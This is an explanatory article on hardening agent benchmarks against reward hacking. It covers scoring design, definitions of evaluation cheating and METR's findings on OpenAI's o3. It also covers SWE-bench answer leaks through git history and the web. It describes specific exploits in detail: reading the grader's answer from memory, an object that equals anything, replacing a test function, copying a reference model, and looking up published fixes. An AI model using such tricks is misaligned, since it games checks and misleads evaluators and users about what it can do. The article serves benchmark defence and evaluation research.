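# Hardening scoring functions against reward hacking in autonomous agent benchmarks

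## How agent benchmarks score a run and how a score can be gamed

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI agents, together with the software that runs the tasks and marks the results. An agent, in this sense, is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line, a code editor or a browser. Its task may be to repair a bug in a program, to break into a practice server or to change a flight for a simulated customer. After each attempt, or run, a scoring function turns the result into a score. The scoring function is usually a piece of code or a set of tests, and sometimes another language model. The published figure is in most cases the share of tasks that passed. Companies choose models, invest and deploy partly on the strength of such figures, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*

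Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score without doing the task, by a route that the task's designer did not intend. For example, the agent may find a leaked answer, alter the tests or notice that nothing checks some part of the work. A particular way of doing this is called an exploit. The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. An agent in a benchmark run receives no reward, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps the term in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It reasons that models learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned reward, and carry the habit over to benchmarks that resemble training. Hardening a benchmark means changing the scoring function, or the environment around it, so that exploits fail while legitimate solutions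 still pass.

### One coding task from instruction to score

Many later benchmarks copied the design of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) drew its tasks from the public history of 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the issue report is the instruction, the tests are the scoring function, and the developers' own repair is the reference solution, a known correct solution that shows the task is solvable. In 2024 OpenAI and a group of software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and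 released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

One of those 500 concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to the issue report, Django's login function queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The reference solution adds a small check that ends the function early if the username or password is missing. An agent given this task receives the issue text and a copy of Django from before the fix. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that holds the project and the software the project needs. There it can search for the login function, read the code around it, edit it and run the program. The benchmark's software records every step, tool call and piece of written reasoning in a transcript. The agent cannot see the tests that will decide its score, which are called hidden tests.

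The score depends only on the state at the end of the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this with a booking agent: the transcript may end with the agent saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. In the Django task, the outcome is a patch, a file that lists the lines the agent changed. Benchmarks that descend from SWE-bench score the patch in much the same way. In *SIExBench* (2026), where agents repair code that exposes sensitive information, the scoring function resets the project to its faulty version, applies the developers' tests and the agent's patch, and runs everything with the network off. Some of the tests fail before a correct repair and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and check that the patch hasn't broken the rest of the project; SWE-bench runs a median of 51 of these per task.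 If any test fails, the run scores zero.

SWE-bench scores a model by the percentage of tasks it resolves. In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96%, the best result among the models Jimenez and colleagues tried. By February 2026, the best result on the Verified subset was 80.9%.

When tests cannot grade a result, such as a research report or a conversation with a customer, designers often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the result and grades it against written criteria. Anthropic counts flexibility among the strengths of LLM judges, but their verdicts vary from one reading to the next and need regular comparison with those of human graders. LLM judges can also read transcripts to decide whether the agent cheated during a run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used them this way on its own evaluation logs.

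Security engineers would call the line between what the agent can alter and what the scoring function relies on a trust boundary. In the Django task, the agent can alter any file in the project, and the scoring function relies on the hidden tests, the tool that runs them and the results that this tool reports. SWE-bench protects the tests by restoring the test files before scoring, and CAISI found that agents that edited them gained nothing. But Wang and colleagues showed that this protection is incomplete. It covers the files that the developers' own test changes touched, but not new files. The test tool automatically loads a certain kind of settings file that can change how it reports results, so a patch that adds such a file can turn failures into passes without touching a test. This flaw belongs to one of eight classes that Wang and colleagues distinguish, and the remedy is to keep whatever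 produces the verdict where the agent's patch cannot reach it.

### What counts as reward hacking

In CAISI's November 2025 guidance on the problem, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what the designers wanted a task to measure and what they built, and so passing "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide the cases into two categories.

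In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that reveals the solution and that it would not have in the situation the task imitates. The bugs in SWE-bench are old, so an agent with internet access can look up how they were fixed, which a programmer repairing a new bug could not do. CAISI found OpenAI's o3 downloading newer versions of the software it was supposed to fix. Solutions can also leak from inside the sandbox. In one case, CAISI discovered that agents had found the answer to a security puzzle in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.

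In grader gaming, the agent exploits a weakness in the scoring function itself and needs no leaked answer. The designer wants a working repair, but the scoring function can only check whether the tests pass, and some patches pass them without repairing anything. In one of CAISI's examples, a check on the program's internal state was stopping the program under certain conditions. The issue report suggested removing duplicates from the data, but OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead, and the tests passed. Preventing this kind of gaming requires better checks or better protection of the existing ones, whereas designers address contamination by taking information away from the agent, by cutting off the network or cleaning the sandbox.

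Both categories depend on what the evaluator intended. CAISI deliberately disregards whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that its solution was unwelcome, because the measurement is equally wrong either way. The definition used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts more weight on rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the scope of the task, or against its stated rules, that serves as a shortcut to the goal. This label does not imply deceptive intent either. The two institutes' published rates are hard to compare because AISI's include failed attempts, whereas CAISI's headline percentages cover only runs in which the cheating worked.

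OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early example, an agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by RL. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) classed the case as a fault in reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to a goal, because the small rewards had changed which behaviour was best. METR points out that the boat agent had no general knowledge of races and could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. Current models, however, can recognise when they are cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether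 a cheating plan it had just produced matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. A better explanation of the task helps an agent that has misunderstood it, but helps much less if the agent understands the task and takes the shortcut anyway. Such an agent can also search for gaps in the scoring. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes this shift from high-scoring accidents to deliberate cheating.

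Several other things can make a score wrong, or look like reward hacking, and they need different repairs.

The simplest case is an honest failure, in which the agent misreads the issue and submits a faulty patch that fails the tests. An honest but incomplete patch can also pass if the tests cover too little of the requested feature. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the newer benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found such tests, and its human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. The score is wrong when an incomplete patch passes, but an agent that believed it had finished has not gamed anything. Often only the transcript can show whether the agent made an honest mistake or gamed the tests.

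A scoring function can also fail a solution that is unusual but legitimate. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, while booking a flight in the customer-service benchmark τ2-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. The scoring function marked the run as failed. An airline might approve of the loophole less than Anthropic does, because whether a solution is legitimate depends on someone's judgement of what the task was for.

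Training-data contamination occurs before the run, when the model sees a task or its solution during training and memorizes it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents this for the Django login task, where GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix exactly from a fragment of the issue text. Changing the sandbox cannot remove that knowledge, so the usual remedy is to use new, unpublished tasks.

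Finally, an agent's developer can cheat on its behalf. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks with a public leaderboard, reserves the word "cheating" for submitters who alter the benchmark to their advantage or give their agent information about specific tasks. OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions in its agent's program. The team removed the entry, and the company apologised publicly. QuantFlow uploaded each task's tests with its agent, which the company said was an accident. The team removed that entry too but invited a new one. If the model itself reward hacks, the team only sets the score for that run to zero. ForgeCode's agent began its work by writing itself a file of notes, and several times it downloaded the solution from the internet into that file. The team listed this as cheating but gave only the affected runs a zero, as it does for reward hacking.

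Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their search for exploits allows only what a model could see and do during an ordinary run, and excludes any preparation of the agent beforehand. A dataset on Harbor, a hub for agent tasks, also labels the two behaviours separately in 1,000 Terminal-Bench transcripts. The distinction matters in practice because a submitter who controls the agent can give it the answers however well the scoring function works. To counter this, the Terminal-Bench team now requires a transcript for every passing run.

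### The arithmetic of a gamed score

Suppose that an agent does the task in a share *a* of its runs. The scoring function wrongly rejects a share *r* of those. Of the remaining runs, in which the agent did not do the task, a share *h* passes by exploit. The reported score *S* is then

*S* = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

With *a* = 0.40, *r* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.20, honest work adds 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 to the score and exploits add 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. An agent that does 40% of the tasks therefore scores 0.50, and 24% of its passes are exploits.

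The same equation describes any imperfect test, medical tests included. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges that sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones. They show that the reported score is too high whenever the true one lies below *h*/(*h* + *r*), and too low above that point. In the example the threshold is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80, so every agent that does less than 80% of the tasks looks better than it is. The equation also runs backwards, by a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to the statisticians Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

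*a* = (*S* − *h*)/(1 − *r* − *h*)

Here that gives 0.30/0.75 = 0.40, the true value. In principle, one could leave the scoring function unchanged, have people check a sample of runs to estimate *h* and *r*, and correct the score afterwards.

This correction is less useful for agents than it sounds, because *h* depends on the agent as well as the scoring function. It is roughly the share of unsuccessful runs in which the agent tries an exploit, multiplied by the share of those tries that succeed. If the agent tries in 40% of such runs and succeeds half the time, *h* is 0.20. If a new model has the same real ability and exploit success rate but tries in 80% of them, *h* is 0.40 and its reported score rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The correction for the old model would be wrong for the new one. Rankings can also be wrong. A model that never cheats and does 48% of the tasks would score 0.48 × 0.95,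 or about 0.46, and rank below the original agent, which does 40% of the tasks but scores 0.50. CAISI raises the same concern about fairness, that loopholes penalise the models that stick most closely to the intent of the instructions.

Training can make a model try to cheat less often. Hardening aims to lower the attack success rate, which is the share of deliberate cheating attempts that the scoring function accepts. Stricter checks can also reject honest work, which raises *r*. The table keeps *a* at 0.40 and varies the two errors.

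| Scoring function | *h* | *r* | Reported score | Share of passes that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Exploits mostly blocked, honest work unaffected | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 97% |
| Exploits mostly blocked, honest work often rejected | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 96% |
| Exploits possible, honest work often rejected | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 70% |

The third scoring function stops nearly every exploit, but its score is further from the true value than the original function's. In the last row, the reported score equals the true value only because two large errors cancel, and nearly a third of the passes are exploits. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that a scoring function is sound.

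High values of *r* occur in practice. One task in SWE-bench Verified asks for a diagram tool to read the type labels in Python code. The hidden tests call a helper function from the developers' own solution by a name that the issue report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. These were the hard cases, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, but even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of 89 tasks. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. The defects had therefore understated scores by as much as 12 points, slightly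 more than the 10-point overstatement in the example above.

For this reason, a test of hardening needs both the attack success rate and the legitimate pass rate, the share of honest attempts that the scoring function accepts (1 − *r* in the formula). The easiest way to check the legitimate pass rate is to run the reference solution after every change to the scoring function. But the reference solution is only one way of doing the task, and a stricter scoring function can accept it while rejecting other correct solutions. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) therefore also have a language model attempt the task honestly, and they discard any repair that this model can no longer pass.

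## OpenAI's o3 on METR's research engineering tasks

Reward hacking by agents became widely known in 2025, largely because of METR's work on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR tested o3 before its release that April, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* briefly reported that METR had detected attempts at reward hacking in roughly 1% of runs. In June METR published a fuller account, with transcripts, showing that the rate varied widely by task. The model hardly ever cheated on one of METR's two task sets, but on the other it cheated in about 30% of runs, and on one task it cheated every time.

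### Two task sets and their scores

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the two sets, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST is a broad collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The paper uses 97 of them, which take a skilled person between one minute and 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and a scoring function that returns a number between 0 and 1. For many tasks, the score can only be 0 or 1.

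RE-Bench is smaller and harder. It has seven problems in machine learning research, each of which should take an expert about eight hours, and the score is usually a raw measurement. In Optimize a Kernel, the agent writes a kernel (a program that runs on a graphics processor, or GPU) to compute running totals over a very long list, and the score is the logarithm of the time the kernel takes. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent speeds up a script that fine-tunes a language model, and the score is again the logarithm of the time the script takes. In Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest, the agent builds a program that gets an older model, GPT-3.5, to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust. The score is the percentage of 175 held-out problems that the program solves.

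Kwa and colleagues turn such measurements into passes and failures by comparing them with the average score of people who worked on the same task for seven to nine hours. By that standard, o3 succeeded in 40% of its attempts on RE-Bench, where no earlier model in their study had exceeded 11%. On HCAST, where the pass mark is the target score given to human participants for each task, o3 succeeded in 65% of its attempts.

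### Three exploits and the weakness they shared

The scoring function for Optimize a Kernel checked both speed and correctness. It computed the correct answer, ran the agent's kernel on the same input and compared the results. In one run, o3 submitted a kernel that computed nothing. Instead, it searched the running program's memory for the scoring function's answer and returned that. It also disabled the mechanism that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish, a kind of exploit that has since appeared in other GPU benchmarks. The kernel therefore seemed almost infinitely fast and perfectly correct. The weakness was that the code under test could access the correct answer. Running the kernel in a separate process that received only the input would remove that access.

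In another exploit, o3 tampered with the comparison used to score its answer. A Python object can define how it is tested for equality with other objects. o3 returned an object that had the right shape and type, which satisfied the preliminary checks, but that counted as equal to anything, so the scoring function always found a match. This worked because the comparison ran code the agent had supplied. A safer scoring function would copy the agent's result out as plain numbers and compare them somewhere the agent's code never runs.

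In the Rust task, the scoring script called a separate function to compile and test each Rust program, and o3's submission replaced that function with one that always reported success. A trivial program could then get a perfect score. The script needed only the text of the Rust programs from the agent, but it ran the agent's code in the same process that computed the score.

All three exploits worked because the agent's code and the scoring function ran in the same process, so the agent could read or alter whatever the scoring function relied on. A designer could block each exploit separately, for instance by checking that the agent hasn't replaced the evaluator, but the next agent could still tamper with other parts of the program. Running the agent's code in its own process blocks all three exploits by putting a trust boundary between that code and the scoring function.

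Separating the processes would not have helped with Optimize LLM Foundry, because an agent could cheat on that task without tampering with anything. The agent has to make a training script faster while still producing nearly the same model as the original script. The scoring function adds up the differences between the new model's weights and those of a reference model, and accepts any total below 5.3. The reference model was in the sandbox, so an agent could copy it, get a difference of zero, and skip the training, which is the slow part. To prevent this, the designers would have to keep the reference model elsewhere or check that training took place.

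### Why o3 cheated more on RE-Bench

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a rate more than 43 times as high. These numbers come from an early version of o3, though METR saw similar results with the released one. They also include failed attempts, so they overstate how many scores were false. In its summary, OpenAI reports 5 successful cases of tampering in 24 runs of Optimize a Kernel.

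Differences in how thoroughly METR checked the runs may explain some of the gap between RE-Bench and HCAST, but they cannot be the main reason. METR read every o3 run in the three RE-Bench task families where it had already found cheating. On HCAST, it read only the runs that another model had flagged. To account for the whole gap, that model would have had to miss about 42 of every 43 cheating runs.

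METR suggests three possible causes: on RE-Bench the agent can see the entire scoring function, the tasks may be harder, and the scaffolding (the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results) was different.

The visible scoring function is the most convincing of these. An agent needs to know a lot about a scoring function to find an answer in the function's memory or to replace the right part of it. METR adds that reading the code may also give the model the idea of cheating. But visibility can't be sufficient, because o3 could read the scoring function on every RE-Bench task and its rate of cheating still varied widely between them. Presumably it also mattered what the code revealed. On Optimize LLM Foundry, the code showed that a copy would pass, and o3 had access to what it needed to copy. Running the same tasks with the scoring function hidden would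 test the effect of visibility directly, but METR reports no such experiment.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares cheating on easy and hard programming problems. It altered one test in each problem to require a wrong answer, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. The easy set was among the three settings with the highest cheating rates and the hard set was not, which counts against METR's suggestion that difficulty drives models to cheat. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a run counted as cheating only if it passed all the tests, and on a hard problem that generally means solving the rest of the problem too. Some models may have been willing to cheat on the hard set but unable to.

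The scaffolding explanation has been partly tested. In December 2025 a software engineer on a course run by the training organisation BlueDot repeated the Optimize LLM Foundry experiment, using a version of the task that METR had rewritten for a different evaluation framework. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that o3 cheated in all 10 runs. METR had also reported cheating in every run of this task, so on this task at least, the result did not depend on METR's original software. Nobody has shown what HCAST's rate would be under RE-Bench's scaffolding. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, treats METR's rates as specific to their tasks and scaffolding for similar reasons. It advises anyone who publishes such a rate to state whether the agent could inspect the scoring code and whether the behaviour continued once the loophole was closed.

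### Telling o3 not to cheat

To test whether instructions could stop o3 from cheating, METR added four different ones to the Optimize LLM Foundry task, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When another version presented the work as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. The true rates may be slightly higher because METR repeated runs in which OpenAI's systems blocked a prompt as a breach of its usage policy, and the blocked runs may have been more likely to involve cheating.

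The engineer who repeated the experiment first assumed that o3 had misunderstood the task, and told it to train its own model instead of copying the reference model, but o3 kept copying. A much longer prompt that explicitly banned copying did no better. The engineer then added one sentence warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, and cheating fell from 10 of 10 runs to 3 of 10. That is a large drop even for so few runs, but the only check on them was an LLM judge that the engineer had tested on a handful of examples. When the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague on the way to lunch, o3 went back to cheating.

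o3 may have treated the task as a contest. Its messages referred to a scoreboard and an automatic grader, and a threat of disqualification changes what wins a contest, while a clearer task description does not. METR similarly suggests that models may treat its tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

Other experiments also found that instructions do not reliably prevent reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57% of final solutions as reward hacking. Telling models to avoid strategies that would not generalise reduced the rate by about 6 percentage points overall, but DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the instruction. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success when they told models exactly which exploit to avoid. Cheating fell almost to zero in a simulated sales job, though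 by much less in the programming tasks with a false test. A benchmark designer who knows an exploit well enough to forbid it by name could often remove it instead.

On the kernel task, o3's plan was to return the scoring function's own answer. When METR asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 said no ten times out of ten, so ignorance of the rules does not explain its behaviour. On some other tasks, though, o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so its awareness varied from task to task. Answers given afterwards are, in any case, indirect evidence of what the model took into account while it worked.

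METR also compares o3 with the people it paid to attempt the same tasks, whom it calls baseliners. They earned bonuses for good results, so they had a reason to cheat, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way that the models do. METR acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because a person can cheat more simply by starting the clock late, which it has occasionally caught people doing. If that option had not been available, people might have behaved more like o3. Kwa and colleagues report that METR recorded the baseliners' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and that it discarded some HCAST attempts for problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

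### How METR found the cheating runs

On RE-Bench, METR first looked for runs with implausibly good scores. Such scores stand out when a kernel is scored by the logarithm of its running time, because a logarithm has no lower limit. A kernel that appears to finish in 0.001 seconds instead of 100 scores −6.9 instead of 4.6 (with natural logarithms). METR inspected the suspicious runs by hand, then read all of o3's runs in the same task families. METR found far more cases this way, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left ordinary scores.

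HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so a run that cheats can get the same score as one that succeeds honestly. METR therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's outputs and flag anything suspicious, and people then reviewed the outputs it flagged. Both methods raised many false alarms.

To see what each method missed, METR applied both to a set of RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five cheating runs, with two on both lists, two only on the detection model's list and one only on the list of high scores. Ecologists estimate an animal population from two counts by multiplying them and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. The same calculation here gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cheating runs, one more than the two methods found. The numbers are tiny, and the estimate assumes that the methods miss cases independently. Both would probably miss a subtle attempt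 that failed, so six is more likely to be too low than too high. METR warns that its published rates may be serious underestimates.

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) later provided better measurements of these monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, including 103 in which an agent reward hacked without being prompted to, and it also covers deliberate underperformance. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones. When cheating is rare, though, most of the flagged runs are honest. If 7 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, as on HCAST, such a monitor flags about 6 of them along with about 50 honest runs, and someone has to read them all. The measured catch rate may also be too high, because METR found many of the 103 examples through odd scores and keywords such as "hack", and cheating that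 is easy to find that way is probably easy for a monitor to catch as well. In METR's later tests of GPT-5, which *EvilGenie* (2025) cites, 18 of 789 runs on the two task sets involved reward hacking, and the judging model had missed about one case in six.

METR also tried reading o3's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not normally show to outsiders. METR wrote instructions for a classifier, which OpenAI ran on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 most suspicious results and 10 random ones from the rest. The flagged reasoning concerned cheating and closely resembled what o3 had written openly. Ten random results are too few to estimate how much the classifier missed. On the MALT transcripts, access to the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking. METR attributes this to cheats having to appear in the agent's code or other output anyway.

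Even human reviewers cannot always tell whether a model has cheated. When o3 ran the Rust task, it often wrongly assumed that the sandbox contained the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training had probably instilled the habit, but concedes that trying to read answers that don't exist is not clearly cheating. On another RE-Bench task, models used forbidden operations and often scored very well. METR left that task out of its figures because it could not tell whether the models were cheating or had forgotten the instruction. It expects such judgements to get harder as models improve, because reviewers need to know a field well to tell a brilliant optimisation from a trick.

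### Repairing the scoring function instead of punishing the model

METR advises developers against relying on training that penalises a model whenever it is caught cheating. The model can avoid the penalty either by cheating less or by making its cheating harder to detect, and the reward is the same for both. The measured rate of cheating would fall either way, so the developer could not tell which had happened. METR cites early experiments in which strong pressure of this kind led models to conceal their cheating.

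o3 described its exploits openly in its reasoning, comments and messages, and its cheating programs usually failed in ways that anyone who ran them would notice. METR considers this openness useful because it gives early warning that a model's aims differ from its users'. If training removed the visible cases but left the tendency to cheat, developers would lose that warning.

METR's alternative is to use the detector to improve the scoring function. When it finds a cheating run, the developers study the exploit and fix the scoring function so that the exploit no longer raises the score, even when no one is monitoring the run. The model gains nothing by hiding the exploit, because no penalty depends on detection.

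The argument concerns training, but it applies equally to benchmarks. In the evaluation that OpenAI summarised, METR gave successful reward hacks a score of zero. That corrects the total only for the cheating that METR found. And if an agent cheats in every run of a task, the zeros do not show whether it could have done the work. After the scoring function is repaired, the agent has to attempt the task honestly or fail, so the score again measures whether it can do the task.

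METR admits that repair is harder. Someone has to understand each exploit and fix it without rejecting honest solutions, and a fix that blocks one exploit may leave many others. Like punishment, repair also depends on detecting the exploit first, and it leaves the model still inclined to look for the next one. METR allows that more training in following users' intentions, across more varied settings, might remove this inclination, but it notes that models from several developers were still cheating even though they all had commercial reasons to stop it. Some scoring functions also can't be repaired this way. When the reward depends on a judge's opinion of the work, a model can learn to persuade the judge, and there may be no faulty code to correct.

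## SWE-bench: answers left within the agent's reach

An agent on SWE-bench can cheat without tampering with the scoring function, because the project's developers have already fixed the bug and published the fix. If the agent finds and submits that fix, the patch repairs the program and correctly passes the tests, so better tests cannot catch this kind of cheating. Whether an agent can cheat this way depends on what it can access while it works, and evaluators have repeatedly underestimated that access.

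### Why the fix is still there

The agent receives the project as it stood just before the fix, but the builders of a SWE-bench task start from a copy of the project's whole repository. The repository uses git, a program that saves each change as a commit, recording which lines changed and usually why. Setting the files back to an earlier commit does not delete the later ones. If someone copies a repository in 2023 to build a task from a 2019 bug, the copy contains four years of later commits, including the fix. An agent can find the fix by searching the commit descriptions for a phrase from the issue report.

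SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks in several programming languages, had the same problem. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that the original setup reset the files to the starting commit but left the history intact.

The fix is also in later releases of the software, which anyone can download from a package registry, a public server for ready-made software. GitHub shows the original pull request line by line, and other sites archive or mirror the code.

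### From a bug report to a training run

In September 2025 a user reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were reading commits made after the point in the repository's history that the task recreates. Two members of the SWE-bench team responded on Hacker News. One called it a classic bug and said the team had believed its code for removing later history was sufficient, then found that it wasn't and patched it. The other said the problem seemed to affect only more recent models, perhaps because they had learned to reward hack in training, and that this was partly why it had surfaced late.

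That explanation is plausible, because training tasks can have the same leak. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its models copied existing solutions in training runs as well as in benchmark runs. In training, a copied fix passes the tests and so earns a reward.

At least one lab evaluated its model without the SWE-bench patch. Around the start of 2026, IQuestLab announced that its open-source model IQuest-Coder-V1 had scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which would have put it slightly ahead of the best models of the time. Readers of the lab's published transcripts found that the model had looked up future commits. The lab had used old copies of the benchmark's sandboxes that still contained the later history. One commenter on Hacker News took the publication of the transcripts as a sign that this was an honest oversight. The lab repeated the evaluation in the official environment and corrected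 the score to 76.2%, according to a technical review, aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*. The difference is 26 of the 500 tasks. The model may have copied more than 26 fixes, since it could presumably have solved some of the tasks whose fixes it copied without help.

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, encountered the leak during an RL run for Laguna M.1, whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's size as 225.8 billion parameters. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that the new score of about 64% would have placed the model first on the leaderboard, above much larger ones, but its results on other benchmarks had not made the same jump. The transcripts showed that the agent had searched the whole commit history for terms from the task, opened the commit with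 the fix and used it as a guide to the expected answer.

Poolside removed the later history, read more transcripts and found that the agent also tried to download the original project from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, the agent looked in web archives, on another code-hosting site and in package registries. Some of these attempts failed, but it kept trying new places. Adams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' agents.

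Someone had reported the leak in SWE-Bench Pro as early as 2025. In May 2026 Datacurve, the maker of a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, found that the sandboxes still shipped with the full commit history and that Claude models were reading the answers there, VentureBeat reported. In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because agents could copy from the commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. After the switch, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the leak may explain only part of the change in ranking.

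### Cursor's review of 731 runs

The most detailed count of copied answers comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer 2.5. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes an LLM judge that read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. The judge was given the task and the transcript but not the pass or fail result. It classified 63% of the successful runs as ones in which the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Across all 731 runs, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the repository's history in 9%.

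Some agents found more than the fix. One found a web page that mirrored the benchmark's data, including the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they required into its code. A task from the related benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual involved a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent could not reproduce the bug because the copy of jq installed in the sandbox was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

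Jain then repeated the evaluation with the history sealed and the internet restricted. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while an older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one percentage point. Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models rank, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the study's largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus's score fell much less than the 63% suggests. If 63% of its passes were copies, the agent worked out the answer in only about 32% of all tasks. Yet it solved 73% when it had to work alone, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the copied tasks itself. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar proportion in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A frontier model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or 68%. In both cases, the agent often copied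 to avoid work it could have done itself.

Correcting the score by giving zero to runs that cheated, as METR does, would put Opus at about 32% here, much further from 73% than the uncorrected 87%. To estimate what the agent can do alone, the evaluator has to close the leak and rerun the tasks.

A second run also differs from the first by chance, and the restrictions may stop some honest work. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, where blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would have produced more even numbers. The comparison does not show how many of the 186 runs failed because the restrictions blocked something legitimate, such as documentation. The gaps also depend on the prompt. Jain saw more attempts to cheat when the instructions told the model to keep working without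 stopping.

### Closing the leaks one by one

The first repair is to prune the history. The research organisation Epoch AI deletes everything after the date of the issue report, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains. The agent keeps the earlier commits, which programmers often consult to learn why code is written the way it is. But selective deletion can miss routes to the fix. Adams and colleagues found that SWE-bench Multilingual removed other branches of the history but left the tags, which label particular versions and could still lead to the fix. Jain and CAIS replace the entire history with a single new commit, which is safer but also removes the legitimate history. CAIS keeps the original history in a hidden folder in the same sandbox and restores it for scoring. An agent with full access to the sandbox might find that folder, so storing the history elsewhere would be safer still.

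Pruning git also leaves other copies of the code. In one *Maco-RL* task, the agent found the code it was supposed to write in a folder left over from building the software, and copied it into place. In another, the agent found the code in a parallel source folder. The developers deleted these copies, along with installed versions of the project.

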